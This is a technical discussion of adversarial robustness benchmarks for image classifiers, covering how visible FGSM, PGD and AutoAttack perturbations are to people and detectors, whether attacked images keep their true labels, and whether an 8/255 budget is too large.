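The median smallest change is about 1/255 for Lorenz and colleagues' normally trained CIFAR-10 network. AutoAttack succeeded on 56% of images at that size, or about 50% if the 56% includes images the network had already misclassified. Against Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network, AutoAttack's success rate reaches 49.5% only at 8/255. The median smallest change is therefore about eight times as large for that network, and the PSNR floor drops from 48.1 to 30.1 dB.

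The ImageNet results show the same pattern. PGD-Imp fooled the normal ResNet-50 on essentially every image with changes of 1/255. In Tran and colleagues' tests, AutoAttack was allowed changes almost four times as large, but it failed on 54% to 69% of the images that three adversarially trained networks had classified correctly before the attack.

Stopping early should also reduce distortion less on a robust network than on a normal one, because more images need most of the budget. In the *SORA* test, PGD at 9/255 left 54% of images misclassified, and nearly a third of those were still classified correctly at 5/255. On Lorenz and colleagues' normal network, AutoAttack succeeded on every image at 8/255 and on 94% of them at 2/255.

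The pattern of the change may differ too. A network that ignores faint noise has to be fooled in some other way, perhaps by altering the visible parts of an object. Tran and colleagues describe a few cases of this in images that AutoAttack made under an L1 limit, against the CIFAR-10 network trained to resist attacks under several norms. The attack drew a clean ring around a cat's nose, leaving three oddly coloured pixels elsewhere in the image, and faded out a horse's back legs. In a picture of a frog, though, it only scattered off-colour pixels over part of the image.

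Three images can't show how common such patterns are, and there were no matching images from a normally trained network. The L1 limit also makes such shapes easier to produce, since it lets an attack concentrate a large change on a few pixels. Under an L∞ limit, a leg can fade by at most 8 levels out of 255, and a larger shape can form only if neighbouring pixels change in the same direction.

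## Can people or detectors notice the change, and does the object keep its true label?

At the usual perturbation limit of 8/255, most people notice that an image has been altered, and a simple program can flag nearly all of them. People can usually still name the object, but attacks on very robust networks sometimes make it unrecognisable or make it look like a different object.

An attack that people don't notice can still change the object's true class or be flagged by a program. For example, an attack may reshape a horse into such a convincing dog that people call it a dog without noticing that the image was altered.

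### Do people see the change?

*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* includes a survey of 330 people recruited online. Each person judged ten bird photographs in five versions, one clean and four attacked at 1, 2, 4 and 8/255, for a total of 50 pictures. They almost always missed the smallest changes but identified most images attacked at 4/255 or more and over 80% of those at 8/255.

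The survey made the task easier than it would be in practice. Participants first saw examples of clean and attacked images, and the repeated photographs let them compare versions. Four in five pictures were attacked, and someone who answered "altered" every time would have caught all of those. The paper doesn't name the attack behind the survey images, so the results can't be used to compare FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack.

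The same paper reports AutoAttack results at these four budgets for networks trained to tell 200 bird species apart. The table gives a ResNet50's accuracy in percent. SIP-AT is the paper's own form of adversarial training, which leaves the most informative pixels of each training image unchanged.

| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 73.72 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
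| Adversarial, with PGD | 34.63 | 27.79 | 22.19 | 13.37 | 4.59 |
| SIP-AT, regions chosen by a network | 57.21 | 43.97 | 31.68 | 13.67 | 1.64 |

At 1/255, AutoAttack fools the normally trained network on 99.8% of the images it first classified correctly, but fools the PGD-trained network on only 20%. It needs 4/255 to reach 61% on the PGD-trained network, and most people notice a change of that size. An attacker can therefore fool the normal network with an almost invisible change, but usually needs a visible one to fool the PGD-trained network.

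In *Hide and Seek*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) ran a larger study of 20 attacks on six datasets, with a budget of 8/255 for the attacks that need one. They collected about 30,000 judgements from computer science students. One group saw each image beside its original, another saw it with three clean images from the same dataset, and a third saw it alone. The table shows how often participants called an image altered or suspicious.

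| Reference shown | All attacks | Noise-based attacks | Clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original image | 75.9% | 62.0% | 5.2% |
| Three other clean images | 62.2% | 49.4% | 12.5% |
| None | 67.9% | – | 23.7% |

(The noise-based column leaves out backdoor attacks, which tamper with the network or its training data.)

The noise-based average covers nine attacks, including FGSM, PGD, APGD and Carlini-Wagner. The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the smallest change, and participants noticed it only 23.3% of the time, even when they saw the original beside it. The other eight attacks average about 67%.

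Among the noise-based attacks, those with more pixel error were usually easier to notice. FGSM had the most pixel error, with a PSNR of 30.4 dB compared with 31.9 dB for APGD and 32.8 dB for PGD (lower means more error), so its changes were probably the most noticeable of the three. The study didn't test the full AutoAttack, but APGD accounts for most of AutoAttack's successes on soundly trained networks.

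Participants flagged more attacked images when they had no reference than when they had three clean examples, but they also flagged almost twice as many clean images. The gap between the two rates fell from 49.7 percentage points with the examples to 44.2 without them, so participants seem to have become more suspicious but no better at telling the images apart. Liu and colleagues nevertheless take the higher rate for attacked images as evidence against the idea that people unfamiliar with a dataset are easier to fool.

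False alarms also limit how useful human checks would be. Suppose 100 of 10,000 images had been attacked and people flagged images at the rates for noise-based attacks with three references. They would catch 49 of the attacked images but also flag about 1,230 clean ones, so fewer than 4% of the flagged images would have been attacked.

Noise is also harder to see in a crowded scene than against a blue sky or a white wall. Participants rarely flagged clean ImageNet pictures, but with no reference they flagged almost half of the clean images in MNIST-M, which places handwritten digits over patches of photographs. The study enlarged the 32-pixel images fourfold and slightly shrank the ImageNet pictures, which may also have made noise easier to see in the enlarged images.

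Graded scores show how badly a change spoils a picture, which yes-or-no answers don't. In *Stealthiness Assessment of Adversarial Perturbation*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues asked 60 observers to compare 10,586 successful attack images with their originals and grade each from 0 to 1. Observers who saw a difference within five seconds rated how annoying it was. Those who didn't looked at an amplified map of the differences, and the score depended on how much amplification they needed to see them.

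Scores of 0.8 or more meant that the change was hard to see. Most of these images came from the Carlini-Wagner attack and from FGSM, mostly at a budget of 0.005 (1.3/255). One FGSM image at 0.04 (about 10/255) scored 0.33, in the "annoying" range. The study also included PGD and Square Attack, but its list of settings gives budgets for FGSM and only step sizes for PGD, so it doesn't compare FGSM and PGD at equal budgets.

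(The observers may have agreed less than the final scores suggest. The study discarded any score outside the 95% confidence interval for the mean. With 15 observers, that interval extends only about half a standard deviation either side of the mean, so the rule would remove roughly 60% of normally distributed scores.)

### Can a similarity score replace the observers?

In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to judge images altered in seven ways, including L∞ and L2 noise, warping and recolouring, each at several strengths. LPIPS correlated well with people's judgements across all seven. They then used LPIPS instead of an L∞ or L2 budget to limit attacks and to train networks.

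The correlations in *Hide and Seek* are weaker. A value of 1 would mean that the measure ranks the attacks in the same order as people's detection rates. (For PSNR and SSIM, where higher means closer, the signs are reversed here.)

| Comparison | LPIPS | PSNR | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| All attacks, original shown | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| All attacks, three references | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| All attacks, no reference | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
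| Noise-based attacks, three references | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.77 |

Differences between the two studies could explain this. *Hide and Seek* includes stickers and photo filters, which can change an image a lot without looking suspicious. Laidlaw and colleagues varied the strength of each attack, and any sensible measure should rank a stronger version of the same attack above a weaker one.

The quality of the answers is a less likely explanation. Liu and colleagues also tried Mechanical Turk and abandoned it after 200 questionnaires because workers answered almost at random, even when the two images were identical. But random answers would normally weaken a correlation, so they can't easily explain why Laidlaw and colleagues found a strong one.

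For noise-based attacks, PSNR did about as well as LPIPS. In the 60-observer study it was the best of the existing measures, although its correlations with the observers' scores were below 0.89. One FGSM image in that study had a higher PSNR (28.4 dB) than an image made by a warping attack (27.4 dB), but observers preferred the warped one.

Among the noise-based attacks in *Hide and Seek*, the largest change to any pixel value (L∞) had a correlation of only 0.05 with detection, compared with 0.75 for the L2 size of the change. Most of these attacks had the same L∞ budget, while DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner changed a few values more but the image much less overall. The bird survey found that raising the budget of a single attack makes it more visible, but an L∞ budget is a poor guide to which of two different attacks people will notice.

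### Do people still see the original class?

Bartoldson and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on whether images keep their true labels after AutoAttack. Three members of their team and GPT-4 each labelled the 2,629 CIFAR-10 images that their most robust network got wrong under AutoAttack at 8/255, choosing one of the ten classes and giving a confidence level. The three people then labelled the clean versions.

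On average, the people named the original class in about 64% of the attacked images, while GPT-4 did so in 44%. The people's accuracy was about 25% lower than on the clean versions, and each person's accuracy dropped by at least 21%.

Bartoldson and colleagues counted an image as valid if at least two of the four raters named the original class, or if one rater did so with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 (28%) were not. In 39% of the invalid images, most raters made the same mistake as the network, such as seeing a bird where there had been a cat. In the rest, they saw no clear object of the original class.

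The rule is lenient, because one confident person can make an image valid even if everyone else disagrees. However, the attack didn't cause every error, since people also mislabelled some clean images. Another weakness is that the four raters included the researchers and GPT-4.

The share of adversarial examples that are invalid may also differ from 28%. The network misclassified 632 of the 10,000 test images before any attack, and AutoAttack normally leaves such images unchanged. If the 2,629 images include those 632, only 1,997 were adversarial examples. The invalid share would then be 36% if all 727 invalid images had been attacked. It would be lower if some of the 727 were unmodified images that people found hard to classify.

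If 28% of AutoAttack's successes on this network were invalid, counting only the valid ones would lower its success rate from 21.3% to about 15%. The same correction shouldn't apply to other networks, because AutoAttack can usually fool a normally trained network with a faint change that leaves the object intact. Such changes fool a very robust network less often, so the successes there probably include more images in which the attack altered the object itself.

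Earlier research that Bartoldson and colleagues cite fits this explanation. A 2023 study by Gaziv and colleagues found that attacks on robust networks misled people more easily than attacks on ordinary ones. In a 2018 study by Elsayed and colleagues, attacks on ordinary networks misled people only when viewing time was short.

PGD can change the class too. Bartoldson and colleagues show an image of a horse that looks like either a horse or a dog after the ten-step PGD attack used in training, but they don't report how many images change this way. Adversarial training may therefore sometimes teach a network to call an image a horse when people would call it a dog.

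Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) studied the opposite error in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. They made small changes to images that altered the class people saw but not the class the network predicted. Some of these changes stayed within a budget at which the network was provably robust.

If the perturbation budget is large enough to change an image's true class, a robustness test still counts the network's unchanged answer as correct, although people would call it wrong. A network with perfect robust accuracy at that budget must therefore get some images wrong by human standards.

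### Counting only images above a similarity threshold

Asking people about every image is slow, so Hameed and György used SSIM to screen out badly distorted ones. They ran 20-step PGD on three adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, raising the perturbation budget beyond the usual 8/255. On Mądry and colleagues' network, accuracy fell from 45.9% at 8/255 to 14.5% at 20/255, so the success rate on images classified correctly before the attack rose from 47% to 83%.

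Some of the images at 20/255 no longer showed the original object. In attacks on one network, pictures of aeroplanes and deer had turned into a frog, a dog and a bird. Part of the apparent loss of robustness therefore came from images that people would also have labelled differently.

PGD keeps changing an image after its first success, so an earlier image may be better than the final one. Hameed and György's filtered attack checks the image after every step and keeps the successful version with the highest SSIM. Requiring an SSIM of at least 0.7 barely lowered the filtered attack's success rate. At a stricter threshold of 0.8, the filtered attack succeeded on about 6% to 11% more images than ordinary PGD.

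Most of PGD's successes at large budgets therefore don't depend on ruining the image, because the attack had found an adversarial example closer to the original image at an earlier step. The same filter can't improve FGSM's results, because FGSM produces only one image. Hameed and György didn't test AutoAttack.

An SSIM threshold can't confirm that people see the original class, because a few well-placed changes can turn a cat into a bird and leave most of the picture intact. In Tran and colleagues' tests at a perturbation budget of 0.03, AutoAttack's images had an average SSIM of about 0.95 on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. If Bartoldson and colleagues' images scored similarly, nearly all of the 727 invalid ones would have passed a threshold of 0.7. SSIM is still useful for rejecting badly damaged images.

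None of these studies compares the share of valid adversarial examples under FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack on both normally and adversarially trained networks. The label counts cover AutoAttack on one robust network, and the filtering results cover PGD on three. We therefore don't know whether AutoAttack's extra successes over PGD are less often valid, though they might be if they come from images that need larger changes.

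### Can a program flag the images?

Lorenz and colleagues argue that AutoAttack at 8/255 is a poor benchmark because its changes are unrealistically strong and easy to detect. They support this with a detector based on the Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of wave patterns. For one colour channel of an $N \times N$ image, the strength of each pattern is the magnitude of

$$F(u,v) = \sum_{h,w} x_{hw}\, e^{-2\pi i (uh+vw)/N}.$$

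Small values of $u$ and $v$ describe broad areas of light and dark, and larger values, up to $N/2$, describe fine detail. Most of a photograph's strength is in the broad patterns, so noise that adds fine detail can stand out even if it is faint. The detector computes these magnitudes for clean and attacked images, and a simple classifier learns from them to tell the two sets apart.

The size of the change determines how much there is to detect. If $F_\delta$ is the transform of the change alone, the average of $|F_\delta|^2$ over all patterns equals the sum of the squared pixel changes:

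$$\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{u,v} |F_\delta(u,v)|^2 = \sum_{h,w}\delta_{hw}^2.$$

Cutting every pixel change from 8/255 to 1/255 reduces the average squared change by a factor of 64. The direction of the changes also matters, because two sets of changes of equal size can form different patterns.

Lorenz and colleagues found that FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack were about equally easy to detect at the same budget. Minimum-norm attacks such as DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner often escaped detection, which is consistent with the formula. In *Hide and Seek*, the mean squared error on the 0–255 scale was 59 for FGSM, 43 for APGD and 35 for PGD, but less than 4 for Carlini-Wagner.

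Lorenz and colleagues also score each attack by multiplying its success rate by the detector's miss rate. For example, an attack that always fools the classifier but escapes detection 2% of the time scores 2%. One that fools the classifier on 90% of images and escapes detection half the time scores 45%. The second attack would be more useful to someone who has to get past this detector, but it is worse at finding the classifier's mistakes.

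The results support the claim that images attacked at 8/255 are easy to detect, but they don't show a fault specific to AutoAttack. FGSM or PGD at the same budget would produce images that are about as detectable and would find fewer errors. Reducing the budget would address the objection more directly. On the normally trained CIFAR-10 network, AutoAttack still succeeded on 94% of images at 2/255, where the largest possible squared error is one sixteenth of that at 8/255.

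The comparison also used normally trained networks. Adversarially trained networks, which RobustBench mainly ranks, usually take larger changes to fool, so even a minimum-norm attack would often leave a much stronger trace. The advantage that minimum-norm attacks had over the detector may therefore be much smaller on these networks.

Finally, the attacks targeted only the classifier. An attacker who knew about the detector could try to fool both at once, so high detection rates against standard attacks don't show that the combined system is secure.

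### Is 8/255 too large a budget?

*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* takes a similar position to Lorenz and colleagues, arguing that changes at 8/255 may be too easy to notice to count as successful attacks. It says small budgets matter more because a human operator could spot larger changes. This is a good argument for systems in which someone checks the images, but many classifiers run without such checks, and their mistakes can do harm even when the image looks odd.

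The main reply is that a robustness benchmark measures worst-case error, not whether people can notice the change. If a network classifies a slightly grainy photo of a cat as a dog, it has made a mistake that a person wouldn't make, even if the grain is obvious.

A larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does, so robust accuracy at any budget below 8/255 is at least as high as true robust accuracy at 8/255.

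This reply answers the objection about visibility but not the one about labels. When AutoAttack turns an image of a horse into one of a dog, the benchmark counts "dog" as an error. Leaving out the 727 invalid images would raise the accuracy of Bartoldson and colleagues' network from 73.71% to 79.49%. They recommend removing such images from the test and designing attacks that preserve the class. Removing images would need care, because an attack on a different network might spoil different ones.

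A lower bound at 8/255 also doesn't determine which network is best at smaller budgets. In the bird table, the PGD-trained network is more accurate than the SIP-AT network at 8/255 (4.59% vs. 1.64%) but less accurate at 1/255 (27.79% vs. 43.97%), where people almost always miss the change. On CIFAR-10, a WideResNet trained with PGD leads its SIP-AT counterpart by nine points at 8/255 but trails it by about one point at 1/255. Ranking the networks at 8/255 alone would put the PGD-trained one first in both cases, even for a user mainly concerned with attacks that people can't see.
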